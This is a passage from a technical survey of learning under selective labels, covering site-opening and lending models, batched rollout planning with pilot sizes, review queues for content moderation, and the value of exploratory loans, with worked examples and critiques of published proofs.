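If the true rate at level 0 is 70%, a lender using the logistic model turns away a profitable group. Everything the lender observes matches its predictions, so its belief is a decoy in the sense of Slivkins and colleagues.

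If the model family is wrong, a shrinking exploration set may not be enough to correct its predictions. Suppose 1% of the lender's loans go to level 0 and the rest are split equally between levels 1 and 2. The maximum-likelihood model fits all three levels with only two coefficients, and 99% of the data come from the upper two levels. Its prediction for level 0 therefore rises only from 64% to about 65%, and the lender still rejects the group. A model with a separate rate for each level would correctly predict 70% from the same loans. Rigid models can make predictions about rejected candidates without the exploration that flexible models need, but when their assumptions are wrong, exploration may barely change those predictions.

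### Proposition 1

Let μₜ be the failure rate among the listed sites that the firm has not yet opened in round t, and let μ* be the failure rate among the sites that the Bayes-optimal classifier approves. Jacquillat and Li's Proposition 1 states that, for any γ > 0 and a large enough target,

μₜ ≤ μ* + ε̄/(N + 1)^s, where s = min(α, 1)·(1/2 − γ).

The constant ε̄ does not depend on N, and γ can be arbitrarily small but not zero. An imperfect classifier that approves the same sites as the Bayes-optimal one can do no better than μ* in the long run, so the second term is the part of the failure rate that learning removes.

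The proof adds up four sources of error.

| Source of error | Order of its size after N openings |
|---|---|
| Sites the firm has already opened | 1/N^(1/2 − γ) |
| Sites whose estimated probability is badly wrong | 1/N^(1/2 − γ) |
| Sites close to the cut-off | 1/N^(α·(1/2 − γ)) |
| The exploration set | 1/√N |

The first source is the depletion of the pool. To handle the other three, the proof uses a tolerance ν that shrinks like 1/N^(1/2 − γ). If a site's estimated probability is within ν of the truth, the model can misjudge the site only if its true probability is within ν of the cut-off. The list therefore differs from the Bayes-optimal one only at sites with larger estimation errors, sites near the cut-off and sites in the exploration set. Let q be the share of all sites in these three groups, and let p* be the share that the Bayes-optimal classifier approves. The failure rates on the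 two lists then differ by at most 2q/p*. The bound divides by p* because a mistake about a given share of all sites affects a larger fraction of a short list. With p* = 50% and q = 1%, the difference is at most four percentage points.

The inequality is only an upper bound on μₜ, so by itself it doesn't show that the model approves the right sites. In the example with three categories, a model that approves only city sites has a failure rate of 10%, below μ* = 20%, yet it wrongly rejects every suburban site. This would suit a firm that wants successes from as few openings as possible, provided the city sites didn't run out, but not a lender, because each suburban candidate it turned away would add 0.2 to its regret. The proof shows more than the proposition states, since a small q means that the two classifiers disagree about few sites in either direction.

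### How candidates near the cut-off slow learning

If we ignore γ and set ε̄ to 1, the excess failure rate after 10,000 openings is at most 10,000^(−1/2), or 1%, when α = 1, and at most 10,000^(−1/4), or 10%, when α = 1/2. The firm would need 100 million openings to bring the second bound down to 1%. Halving the bound takes 4 times as much data when α = 1 and 16 times as much when α = 1/2. With a more realistic γ of 0.05, the bounds after 10,000 openings rise to 1.6% and 12.6%.

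The abstract of *Learning to Cover* describes the result as convergence at the "standard square-root rate". The guaranteed rate matches that description when α ≥ 1, apart from the small allowance γ, but is much slower when many candidates are near the cut-off.

The slower rate matters less to a decision-maker who measures regret. Approving a site with a 49% chance of success when the cut-off is 50% adds 0.01 to regret, in the reward units used earlier. If every estimate is within ν of the truth, the decision-maker misjudges at most a share C·ν^α of the sites, and each mistake adds at most ν. The average regret is then at most C·ν^(1 + α). With C = 1 and ν = 0.01, this is 0.0001 per candidate for α = 1 and 0.001 for α = 1/2. Failure rates are more sensitive to these mistakes, since a site near the cut-off fails about half the time while the average approved site may fail far less often.

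Raising α above 1 makes classification easier but does not improve the bound. In the three-category example, no site is within 20 points of the cut-off, so once the firm has a reasonable number of outcomes from each category, its chance of putting a category on the wrong side falls exponentially. The proof still allows an error of order 1/√N, partly because it uses a normal approximation to the distribution of the estimate, which has an error of this size. A sharper argument could remove this part, but not the loss from the exploration set, which is of the same order and which the firm incurs however easy the classification is.

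### The first step of the proof

To show that the estimate of θ is accurate, Jacquillat and Li treat the outcomes as independent once all the selections are known. A site's features determine its chance of success before the firm opens it, but later selections depend on earlier outcomes and so carry information about them. In the two-loan example, the first borrower had a 50% chance of repaying beforehand, but the existence of a second loan shows that the first borrower repaid.

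The error appears in a short calculation in the e-companion, the online appendix to the article. Let Y be the selections in all rounds and Z the outcomes. The e-companion correctly writes their joint probability as a product over rounds s:

p(Z, Y) = ∏ p(Zₛ | past, Yₛ)·p(Yₛ | past).

The e-companion then writes p(Y) = ∏ p(Yₛ | past) and divides the first expression by the second, which leaves a product of separate outcome probabilities. But "past" includes earlier outcomes, which p(Y) must average over. In the two-loan example, the probability of a second loan is 1 if the first loan is repaid, but 1/2 overall. The probability of two loans and two repayments is 1/4, so the chance that both borrowers repaid, given that there were two loans, is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. The e-companion's division gives (1/4)/1 = 1/4, the answer for two independent borrowers.

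The published e-companion does not address this problem. It mentions that success indicators may depend on earlier openings, but not that openings depend on earlier successes. It then applies a 1971 theorem by Hoadley for observations that are independent but not identically distributed. Neither this step nor the next, a Berry–Esseen bound on how far a distribution is from normal, is justified without independence.

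The formula for the estimate stays the same because the selection probabilities p(Yₛ | past) don't involve θ; the firm chooses based on what it has already seen. Maximising the joint likelihood therefore gives the same θ as maximising the product over sites. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) uses this fact for a class of models that includes yes-or-no outcomes, and needs a further condition to show that the estimate is approximately normal. There are earlier normality results for designs that respond to outcomes, and *Asymptotic Properties of Covariate-Adjusted Adaptive Designs* credits a general one to Rosenberger, Flournoy and Durham in 1997.

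### What a martingale argument would need

The maximum-likelihood estimate solves the equation

Σ (zᵢ − f_θ(xᵢ))·∇f_θ(xᵢ) / (f_θ(xᵢ)·(1 − f_θ(xᵢ))) = 0,

where the sum runs over the opened sites and zᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At the true θ, each term has a mean of zero given the past, so this sum is a martingale for the same reason as the earlier sum of deviations.

A martingale central limit theorem can replace the one for independent data. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) explains that, besides a mean of zero, nearly all such theorems require that no single term dominate the sum and that the total variance become predictable as the data grow. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) states the variance requirement as convergence of the average conditional variance to a constant. The mix of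 sites the firm opens must therefore become predictable, much as Lai and Wei required for least squares.

*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows when this fails in a similar setting, where the number of rounds is fixed and the number of observations in each round grows. A decision-maker chooses between two options and estimates the difference in their average rewards. If one option is better, common bandit methods eventually favour it at a predictable rate, and the usual estimate is approximately normal. If the two are equally good, as in the simulation by Khamaru and colleagues, the estimate is not normal even with unlimited data. The firm has the same problem with a category exactly at the cut-off, because chance decides whether the category is on the list. The margin condition excludes this case. Zhang and colleagues fix their estimate by computing it separately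 in each round and combining the results. This works because choices within a round do not depend on that round's outcomes.

The firm's schedule also helps, because in the plan that Jacquillat and Li derive, each round is eventually much larger than all earlier rounds combined. Most of the data come from the latest round, whose outcomes are independent given the earlier rounds. Bibaut and Kallus give an example in which an experimenter tries two equally good options at random, then mostly uses the one with the better record. The average for each option is approximately normal if the random phase is a vanishing share of the data, but not if it makes up half.

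Proposition 1 can do without normality altogether, because it needs only a limit on how often the estimate is far from the truth. Consider a model with one parameter, and suppose that no term in the sum above exceeds b in size. This holds if success probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 and the slope of f is bounded. By Azuma's inequality, the sum at the true θ is below b·√(2N·ln(2√N)) in size, except with probability 1/√N. If the sum also changes by at least cN for each unit change in θ, the estimate is within

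(b/c)·√(2·ln(2√N)/N)

of the truth. At N = 10,000, the square root is 0.033, compared with 0.01 for 1/√N. The gap grows so slowly that any allowance γ > 0 eventually covers it. The conclusion of Proposition 1 can therefore hold despite the faulty step, provided that the information about θ grows in proportion to N.

A shrinking exploration set may not meet that last requirement. Suppose the model wrongly approves only city sites, which are 25% of the pool, and the exploration set is another 1%, half suburban and half rural. About 190 of the next 10,000 openings are suburban. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin is 9.8 points for the suburban rate and 1.4 points for the city rate. Both margins go to zero as the firm opens more sites, but the suburban margin shrinks more slowly because the suburban share of openings keeps falling. The e-companion requires the Fisher information matrix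 to be positive definite in every round, which allows the information about suburban sites to become arbitrarily small relative to N.

In this example the slow learning does no harm. The suburban rate is 20 points above the cut-off, and the chance that an estimate from 190 outcomes falls on the wrong side is less than one in a million. Slow learning is a more serious problem if the poorly observed part of θ also determines how the model classifies sites near the cut-off. With rounds of similar size, an exploration share of 1/√N yields a number of labels proportional to √N. The error in that part of θ then falls like N^(−1/4), and with α = 1 the share of misjudged sites falls at the same rate. Ignoring constants, that share is 10% at 10,000 openings, instead of 1%. More exploration would speed up the learning but break the limit that Proposition 1 places on the exploration set.

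### Learning curves on four datasets

Jacquillat and Li's planning model assumes a failure rate with one part that shrinks like 1/(N + 1)^r and another that remains as N grows, rather than using the conditions directly. Proposition 1 is one justification for this form. They also tested it on four public datasets, on bank marketing, credit card default, room occupancy and online shopping.

In each test, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In every round, they drew ten cases at random from those the model classified as positive, added the outcomes to the training data and refitted the model. They used no exploration set. They measured the classification error on all the cases not used for training, averaged it over ten runs, and fitted a curve of the form g/n^r + β to the results for up to 500 cases.

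| Dataset | Cases | Share positive | Fitted error | Fitted error at n = 10 | Fitted error at n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 4,521 | 11.5% | 0.30/n^0.097 | 24.0% | 16.4% |
| Default | 30,000 | 22.1% | 1/n^0.682 + 0.18 | 38.8% | 19.4% |
| Occupancy | 9,752 | 21.0% | 0.36/n^0.149 | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Online | 12,330 | 15.5% | 0.19/n^0.085 | 15.6% | 11.2% |

The published table lists 19 for the last dataset, where this table lists 0.19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the published figure is probably missing a decimal point.

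The error fell on all four datasets, even though each model chose its own training data. This is some evidence that self-selected data can support learning without deliberate exploration. But the error fell as fast as the square-root rate only on the default data. On the other three datasets, the exponents are between 0.085 and 0.149. At the bank dataset's exponent, halving the error would take nearly 1,300 times as much data.

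A range of 500 cases is also too short to determine the exponent. Between 50 and 500 cases, the curve 0.13 + 0.62/√n stays within 1.3 points of the fitted bank curve. It falls at a square-root rate toward a permanent error of 13%, while the bank curve falls very slowly but has no permanent error. At a million cases, they give errors of 13.1% and 7.9% respectively, a difference that matters a great deal to a firm planning a large expansion.

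The experiment's error covers mistakes on all unused cases, including positives that the model rejects, whereas μₜ in the planning model covers only failures among approved sites. The two can differ widely when positives are rare. A model that rejected every case in the bank dataset would never open a site, yet it would be wrong only 11.5% of the time, which is better than the fitted error at 500 cases.

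## Choosing how many candidates to act on in each round

A firm that opens many sites at once collects a lot of data but wastes many of the openings, because its model is still poor. If it opens only a few, it has little to learn from before the next round. Jacquillat and Li work out how a firm should divide its openings among a small number of rounds when it needs a given number of successes and cannot undo an opening.

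Their first example is a late-stage clinical trial. A drug company recruits patients through 70 to 100 hospitals and clinics around the world, and it activates these sites in waves. Each site requires staff, infrastructure and coordination with health agencies. Jacquillat and Li cite an estimate that about 80% of sites miss their recruitment timelines. The company watches enrolment at the first sites before choosing the next ones. Vaccination campaigns, disaster relief and venture capital also involve many commitments but only a handful of rounds.

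Let Aₜ be the number of sites the firm opens in round t, and Bₜ the number of those that succeed. With T rounds and a target of m successes, the firm's problem is to

minimise A₁ + … + A_T subject to P(B₁ + … + B_T ≥ m) ≥ 1 − δ.

With m = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the firm wants a 99% chance of at least 1,000 successes from as few openings as possible. Every opening costs the same, and successes beyond the target are worth nothing.

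### Replacing the history with a count

The failure rate in the next round really depends on which sites the firm has opened and how each one turned out. A planner who tracked all of this would face an enormous number of possible histories. Jacquillat and Li keep only the number of past openings, N, and set the failure rate among approved sites to

ε·ρ/(N + 1)^r + ε·(1 − ρ).

Here ε is the failure rate with no data, r is the speed of learning, and ρ is the share of the initial failure rate that learning can remove. With ε = 0.4, r = 1/2 and ρ = 1, the failure rate is 40% at first, 13% after eight openings and 5% after 63. The number of successes in each round follows a binomial distribution, and earlier rounds affect it only through N. The firm can therefore choose the size of every round before it opens anything.

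Jacquillat and Li call this simplification conservative. Their convergence result gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and the planning model treats that limit as the actual rate. If real sites fail no more often than modelled ones, any plan that reaches the target in the model is at least as likely to reach it in reality.

This argument needs the limit to hold for whatever model the firm ends up with. The convergence proof adds the small chance that the estimates are badly wrong to the average failure rate, so it limits only the average, which is not enough for a 99% guarantee. Suppose the first round produces a useless model one time in twenty, with a 40% failure rate in the second round, and otherwise a model with a 3.2% failure rate. The average is about 5%, matching the formula's value after 63 openings. A firm that planned for 5% would fall hundreds of successes short whenever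 it got the useless model, so it would miss its target at least one time in twenty instead of one in a hundred.

### The size of a pilot

The trade-off is easiest to see with two rounds. Take r = 1/2 and ρ = 1, and ignore chance for the moment. If the firm opens A sites in the first round, εA of them fail. The second round needs roughly m openings, of which a fraction ε/√A fail. The expected number of failures is therefore about

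ε·(A + m/√A).

The first term rises with A and the second falls. The slope is ε·(1 − m/(2A^(3/2))), which is zero at

A = (m/2)^(2/3).

For m = 1,000, this gives 63 sites. Jacquillat and Li's algorithm opens 65, and the exact optimum, which they found by searching over possible plans, is 60. The initial failure rate ε cancels because it multiplies both terms.

At the optimum, m/√A equals 2A, so the second round has twice as many failures as the first. With ε = 0.4, the expected total is about 76. The firm doesn't have to get the size exactly right, since halving the pilot raises the total only to 84 and doubling it only to 86.

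Regret is the number of extra openings a firm needs compared with one that had the Bayes-optimal classifier from the start. When ρ = 1, the firm with that classifier needs exactly 1,000 openings. With 1,076 openings, the two-round firm would reach its target on average but miss it about half the time. A 99% chance of success requires a safety margin of about 20 more openings, so the exact optimum has a regret of 96. The algorithm's formula for this margin allows for more variation than the outcomes have, so its regret is 104. A firm that opens everything at once without learning needs 1,746 openings, for a regret of 746.

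### More rounds

The same balancing gives the answer for any number of rounds. Let the total number of openings by the end of round t grow like m^f(t). The number of failures in round t is roughly ε·Aₜ/N^r, which grows like m^(f(t) − r·f(t − 1)). In the best plan no round produces far more failures than the others, so this exponent has the same value, g, in every round. The firm starts with no data, so f(0) = 0. It follows that f(1) = g, f(2) = g + rg, and

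f(T) = g·(1 + r + … + r^(T − 1)).

The total must grow in proportion to m, which means f(T) = 1. Solving for g gives the growth rate of the regret:

g = (1 − r)/(1 − r^T).

When r = 1, this becomes 1/T. For r = 1/2, regret grows like m^(2/3) with two rounds, m^(4/7) with three and m^(8/15) with four, and the exponent approaches 1/2 as the number of rounds increases. Without learning, regret grows in proportion to m. Jacquillat and Li prove that no plan improves on the rate g when ρ = 1 and δ is small enough relative to the target.

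The next table gives their results for a target of 1,000 successes, with ε = 0.4, r = 1/2, ρ = 1 and δ = 1%.

| Rounds | Exponent g | Regret of the algorithm | Regret of the exact optimum | Openings per round in the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 104 | 96 | 60; 1,036 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 79 | 63 | 22; 187; 854 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 73 | 55 | 5; 42; 212; 796 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 73 | 50 | 1; 3; 14; 65; 231; 736 |

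A single pilot brings most of the benefit. It cuts the algorithm's regret by 642 openings, and two further rounds cut it by only another 31. For a trial that needs 100 successful sites, the best two-round plan opens 13 sites and then 113, or 126 in total, compared with 193 without learning. A third round would reduce the total by six. Jacquillat and Li conclude that firms should run a limited pilot before a full expansion.

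Earlier research on bandits also found that a few rounds are enough to bring worst-case regret close to its minimum. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) considers a decision-maker who must group its choices into batches, as doctors often do. With n choices, the number of batches needs to grow only like log log n, which is about 2.6 for a million choices, using natural logarithms. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends this result from two actions to any fixed number.

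### How much the plan depends on the learning curve

The first rounds in the longer plans are implausibly small. The six-round plan opens one site and then assumes the failure rate will fall from 40% to 28%, but a single outcome cannot improve a model that much. The convergence result holds only for large samples. Its constant in front of 1/√N is unknown, but the planning formula sets it to match the initial failure rate.

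The pilot should be larger when the constant is larger. If the failure rate after A openings is 2/√A, it falls below the initial 40% only after 25 openings. The best first round for m = 1,000 is then about 235 sites instead of 63, and the expected number of failures rises from 76 to about 223. This is still far below the 667 failures expected if the firm learns nothing.

The speed of learning also matters, but the evidence on it is inconsistent. In the published curves for the four public datasets, the exponent r is roughly 0.1 for three. The preprint by Jacquillat and Li describes the same experiment but reports exponents between 0.54 and 0.70 for all four, with permanent errors of 1 to 18 percentage points. With ε = 0.4 and no permanent error, the best two-round plan has about 350 expected failures if r = 0.1 and 58 if r = 0.6.

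### Failures that learning cannot remove

If ρ is below 1, some approved sites fail however much data the firm has. With ε = 0.4 and ρ = 1/2, the permanent failure rate is 20%, and even a fully informed firm needs about 1,250 openings for 1,000 successes. Regret excludes those 250 failures because the benchmark has them too.

Jacquillat and Li state that regret then grows at least as fast as √m. When r is 1/2 or less, this lower bound changes nothing, since g is already above 1/2. When learning is faster than that, the bound appears to result from an error. It requires the learning firm's safety margin to be √2 times as large as the benchmark firm's. But once the model is good, both firms have nearly the same failure rate and need nearly the same margin.

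For example, a firm might have a target of one million successes, with r = 1, the same ε and ρ, and a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. If the firm opens 100 sites, then 10,000, then the rest, it has about 64 more failures than the benchmark. Replacing them takes about 80 extra openings, whereas the published lower bound implies a regret of at least 1,100. Permanent failures therefore raise the total cost of the expansion, but they don't seem to slow the firm's progress towards the benchmark.

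### Tests on public datasets

Jacquillat and Li also ran the method on the four datasets, again using a random forest to select the cases the firm could draw from. The firm had three rounds to reach a number of successes, or positive cases, equal to a tenth of the dataset. Over 100 repetitions per dataset, the method needed less than half as many openings on average as random selection.

Random selection is a weak baseline when successes are rare. The bank marketing data contain 521 positives among 4,521 cases, so random selection needs about 3,900 openings to find the 452 successes in the target. Halving that number still leaves more than four openings per success. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using a classifier from the benefit of choosing good round sizes. A firm that opened three rounds of equal size might achieve much of the reduction.

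The saving on the online shopping data can be at most a factor of about 6.5, although the paper describes it as an order of magnitude. The target was 1,233 successes. Random selection would need about 8,000 openings to reach it, and even perfect selection would need 1,233.

These pools are also much smaller than those assumed in the theory. The bank target is 87% of all positives in the data, so the firm has to find nearly every good case, including those that look least promising. The experiment is therefore harder than the problem in the theorem, which makes the savings more impressive.

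### Prior data, adjustments and customers

A firm with past data can start with a smaller pilot. If its number of past cases grows like m^β, the exponent of its regret falls from g to (1 − β)·g + β·(1 − r). With two rounds and r = β = 1/2, regret grows like m^0.58 instead of m^0.67. If the firm has no data but can buy some at a price no higher than the cost of an opening, buying it improves the exponent exactly as much as adding a round would. The purchase works like a first round whose successes don't count towards the target.

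A firm can also revise its plan as outcomes arrive. For a target of 1,000 and four rounds, changing only the size of the last round lowers the algorithm's regret from 73 to 52, because the firm needs a smaller safety margin. Recalculating the plan in every round lowers regret only slightly more, to 50. The first round, for example, has eight sites, and whether five or seven of them succeed makes little difference to a target of 1,000.

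These revisions use only the number of successes so far. They treat ε and r as known, although a real firm would learn about them from the pilot. If 20% of second-round sites failed when the formula predicted 5%, the firm would have good reason to doubt its learning curve and delay the main expansion.

In the last extension, the target is a number of customers, and one site can serve several of them. A customer is covered if at least one nearby site succeeds, so two sites that each fail 40% of the time cover a shared customer 84% of the time. Jacquillat and Li show that the regret exponent stays the same when learning is perfect and nearly all sites serve a bounded number of customers. Their method opens moderately connected sites first, while the model is poor, and saves the best-connected ones for later. In simulations, doubling the target raised regret by 20% to 30%, less than the 45%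 to 59% that the theory predicts for two to four rounds.

### What could break the plan

Under the best two-round plan for 1,000 successes, the firm expects only 1,019. That gives it a 99% chance of reaching the target if the trial sites succeed or fail independently. But they may not be independent, because they compete for patients and a safety scare about the drug would affect all of them at once. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of second-round outcomes would triple the standard deviation of the total and raise the chance of missing the target from 1% to about 22%.

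The plan also assumes the firm knows every first-round outcome before the second round begins. Jacquillat and Li suppose a trial site's recruitment potential becomes clear before the next wave. If only half of the 60 outcomes have arrived by then, the formula predicts about 21 more failures in the second round, which is more than the margin. A fall of two percentage points in success rates between the rounds would have the same effect. For example, demand at vaccination clinics may drop once the most willing people have had their shots.

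Choosing at random among approved sites can also require more openings than choosing the best ones. Jacquillat and Li adopt random choice partly because it keeps the data varied, and they say it suits organisations whose data scientists and planners work separately. In the earlier three-category example, approved city sites succeed 90% of the time and approved suburban sites 70%. A firm that chooses at random needs about 1,250 openings for 1,000 successes. If it chose only city sites, it would need 1,111, and the large pool that the theory requires would contain enough of them. The difference of 139 openings is larger than the entire regret of the two-round plan. But a firm that always takes the top-ranked sites learns little about the others, which it may have ranked wrongly. Jacquillat and Li leave this version of the problem to future work.

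### When human reviewers supply the labels

In the coverage problem, the firm can buy as many labels as it is willing to pay for. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a platform whose labels come from a limited number of human reviewers. It cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts per reviewer each month.

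In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The platform's classifier keeps or removes the post based only on its type, such as text or video. The platform also decides whether to send the post to a queue for human review. Reviewers work on one post at a time. They observe its true harm per period, c, which is negative for a benign post, and reverse the classifier's decision if it was wrong. Sending a post to review is therefore like accepting it, in that it reveals the label, but the label arrives only when the post reaches the front of the queue, which takes longer when the platform sends more posts.

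Leaving a post unreviewed carries an expected loss, because the platform may keep a harmful post or remove a benign one. Let r_k be the expected loss per period for type k under the better of these two choices, keeping or removing. If posts of that type attract views for ℓ_k periods, the expected loss is r_k·ℓ_k for a post that is never reviewed and about r_k·d for one that waits d periods for review.

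Reviewing nothing and reviewing everything both work poorly. Suppose one post arrives in every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If the platform reviews nothing, it incurs the full loss from every post, about twice the loss under a well-run system. If it sends everything to review, the queue keeps growing, and reviewers eventually reach posts only after people have stopped viewing them.

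Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, makes admission depend on the length of the queue. The platform sends a post of type k to review if

β·r_k·ℓ_k ≥ Q_k,

where Q_k is the number of posts of that type already waiting. Reviewers then take a post from the type with the largest queue, after weighting for how quickly they can review it. A larger β sends more posts to review but makes them wait longer. The best balance is β = 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime. With one type, a lifetime of 10,000 periods and r_k = 0.5, the platform sends new posts to review while there are no more than 50 in the queue.

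Regret here is the average extra cost per period compared with a planner who knows how harmful each type tends to be but has the same review capacity. BACID's regret grows like √(Kℓ) when K is small relative to ℓ, whereas the two extreme policies can have regret proportional to ℓ. Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which every deterministic rule that doesn't change over time has regret of at least √ℓ/6, so no such rule can have a better worst-case dependence on lifetime than BACID.

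### Why optimism is not enough

BACID requires the value of r_k. When the platform has to learn it from reviews, a natural approach is to use the highest value consistent with the data so far, which bandit researchers call optimism. Optimism usually encourages exploration, because an action with little data has a wide margin of error, which raises its optimistic estimate.

Lykouris and Weng give an example in which optimism fails. A platform knows that half of all text posts are harmful but has no data on videos, 95% of which are harmful. Text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, so reviewing one is more valuable. Even under the most optimistic estimate, the platform's limit on queued videos is about one forty-eighth of its limit on queued text posts. Reviewers always turn to the longer queue, and with probability at least 1 − 2/n they review no videos in n periods. Without data,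 the platform estimates the average harm of a video at zero and keeps them all. If it instead removed posts when it had no data, the same failure would occur with videos that were 95% benign.

This is a form of incomplete learning, but it arises from competition for reviewers. The optimistic rule accounts for what a review would save on the current post, but not for what the platform would learn from the label about later posts.

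The remedy is a second queue that holds at most one post. A post enters it if the queue is empty and the platform can't yet tell whether posts of that type are harmful on average, meaning that the margin of error for the type's average harm extends beyond a small threshold on both sides of zero. Reviewers always take this post first. The number of such reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they use little capacity in the long run.

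Ignoring logarithms and terms that shrink faster, the average regret of this method after n periods is of order

√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√n.

The second term is the extra loss from not knowing the harm of each type at the start. It vanishes as n grows, so the platform eventually does about as well as if it had known. Another version handles large numbers of types by assuming that a post's expected harm is linear in its features, so reviewing a post of one type also informs estimates for others. Its guarantee depends on the number of features instead of the number of types.

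All of these guarantees assume that reviewers judge every post correctly. They also assume that each type's harmfulness stays constant, although the number of posts and reviewers may vary.

In a simpler queueing problem, learning is harder when the right decision is to accept nobody. *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System* studies a dispatcher who decides whether to admit each arriving customer, and measures regret relative to a fully informed dispatcher. If the best policy is to admit customers whenever the queue is short enough, total regret stays bounded however many customers arrive. If the best policy is to turn everyone away, the dispatcher still has to admit an occasional customer to keep learning, and the paper's bound on regret grows slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of arrivals.

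## Accepting candidates in order to learn

A loan that loses money on average can still be worth making if its outcome, the label, improves the lender's later decisions. The value of the label is the amount it adds to the lender's expected earnings from those decisions. Exploration is worthwhile when this value exceeds the expected loss on the loan.

### A first loan to an unknown group

Suppose all members of a group look alike, and a lender with no data on them treats every repayment rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The lender breaks even when 60% of loans are repaid, so a repaid loan earns 0.4 and a default loses 0.6. The expected repayment rate is 50%, so the first loan loses 0.1 on average. A lender that considers only this loan rejects the applicant. It learns nothing by doing so, and it rejects the next applicant too.

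Under these starting beliefs, the expected repayment rate after s repayments in k loans is (s + 1)/(k + 2). If the first borrower repays, the expected rate rises to 2/3, and each further loan earns 2/3 − 0.6 = 1/15 on average. If the first borrower defaults, the expected rate falls to 1/3 and the lender stops.

Later earnings usually count for less than present ones. With a discount factor γ, a reward from the next applicant is worth γ times the same reward now. For example, γ = 0.9 describes a lender that has a 10% chance of closing after each applicant. The first borrower repays half the time, and a lender that then continues for ever earns γ/(15(1 − γ)) in present terms. The value of the first label is therefore

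(1/2)·γ/(15(1 − γ)) = γ/(30(1 − γ)).

The label is worth more than the 0.1 lost to obtain it when γ is above 3/4. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.3.

A lender can do better than this by stopping if later borrowers default. With that option, the first loan is worthwhile at any discount factor above about 0.68.

A label is useful only if it could change a decision, which becomes less likely as labels accumulate. If 50 of 100 borrowers have repaid, one more repayment raises the estimated repayment rate from 50% to 50.5%. A lender that requires a rate of 60% would need at least 25 more repayments to change its decision, so it has little reason to make another loan just to get a label.

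### The best rule for identical candidates

Wei solved this problem for any break-even rate c and discount factor γ. The lender's record consists of two numbers, the count of labels n and the estimated repayment rate p̂. The starting beliefs above count as two imaginary labels, one repayment and one default. Let V(n, p̂) be the most that the lender can expect to earn from now on. Then

V(n, p̂) = max{0, p̂ − c + γ·[p̂·V(n + 1, p̂₊) + (1 − p̂)·V(n + 1, p̂₋)]},

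where p̂₊ = (np̂ + 1)/(n + 1) is the estimate after a repayment and p̂₋ = np̂/(n + 1) is the estimate after a default. The lender accepts if the second expression in the braces is positive.

The zero stands for rejecting this applicant and all later ones. Rejection leaves the record unchanged, so a lender with good reason to reject one applicant has the same reason to reject the next. The lender therefore only has to decide when to stop lending for good, which mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem.

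Accepting applicants by lottery doesn't help, because it delays both the earnings and the labels. If the lender accepts each applicant with probability π until it gets its next label, it gets a fraction π/(1 − γ + γπ) of the value of accepting right away. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and π = 0.1, that fraction is about 53%.

The best rule is a threshold on p̂ that starts below c and rises towards it as n grows. The threshold starts low because the lender benefits from large swings in its estimate: it can profit from good news by continuing and limit the harm from bad news by stopping. When the estimate is 50%, a repayment raises it by 17 points if n = 2 but by only half a point if n = 100. In the example with γ = 0.7, the estimate starts at 50% and the lender accepts the first applicant. If the first borrower repays and the second defaults, the estimate returns to 50%, but the lender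 now stops.

Wei computed the thresholds by assuming that the lender knows the true rate after 1,000 labels and working backwards from there. The computation took less than a second on a laptop. With c = 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95 or 0.99, the value of lending after 100 labels was already close to its value with full knowledge.

A lender following this rule can still make a permanent mistake. At γ = 0.7, the lender in the example stops lending for good if its first borrower defaults, which happens 30% of the time if the group's true repayment rate is 70%. The lender accepts this risk because the gains from further learning would come too late to cover the cost.

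The answer changes if the lender doesn't discount and cares only about its average reward over an endless series of applicants. Wei proved that such a lender should always accept applicants with some positive probability, however bad the group's record. The group may still be profitable, and the loss from wrongly rejecting it would continue forever, while the average cost per applicant of a long learning phase approaches zero as the number of applicants grows. The theorem gives little practical guidance, since a lender that accepts everyone also satisfies it. Wei suggests learning from a number of loans that grows without limit but more slowly than the number of applicants, such as 1,000 for a million applicants and 10,000 for a hundred million, and then following the estimate.

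### Candidates who differ

*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the rule to applicants described by features. If there are finitely many combinations of features, the best policy is to apply the rule separately to each one.

Each copy needs a discount factor that reflects how often such applicants appear. If a group makes up a share q of applicants, the average discount factor from one member to the next is qγ/(1 − (1 − q)γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 0.91 for a group that makes up 10% of applicants and 0.50 for one that makes up 1%. In the earlier example, the lender would make a first loan to the larger group but not to the smaller one. A lender that maximises its own profit therefore has less reason to learn about rare kinds of applicant.

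Separate copies also can't share information, and 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations. For such problems, Wei gets the rule's inputs from a classifier and bootstrapping, which means refitting a model to many random resamples of the data. The classifier predicts the applicant's repayment probability, and the variation between refitted models indicates how much evidence supports the prediction. For instance, if the refitted models' predictions are near 80% with a standard deviation of four percentage points, the prediction is about as reliable as an average over 100 similar borrowers (0.8·0.2/0.04² = 100).

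In experiments on synthetic and real data with a finite set of feature combinations, Wei's policies needed no tuning and consistently earned more than the alternatives. In the general case, the reported advantage was narrower, in that their results depended less on the choice of parameters.

### The bank loan problem

It is hard to calculate how uncertain a large neural network's prediction is, so *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) avoids calculating it directly. The "bank loan problem" is the lender's problem with a gain of 1 for a repaid loan and a loss of 1 for a default, so the break-even rate is 50%. The paper's method, PLOT, handles each batch of applicants as follows.

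1. Fit a model to the borrowers accepted so far.
2. Pick some or all of the applicants whom this model would reject, and add them to the data as if they had repaid.
3. Fit a second model to the enlarged data.
4. Accept the applicants to whom the second model gives at least a 50% chance of repayment.
5. Delete the invented labels and record the real outcomes of the accepted applicants.

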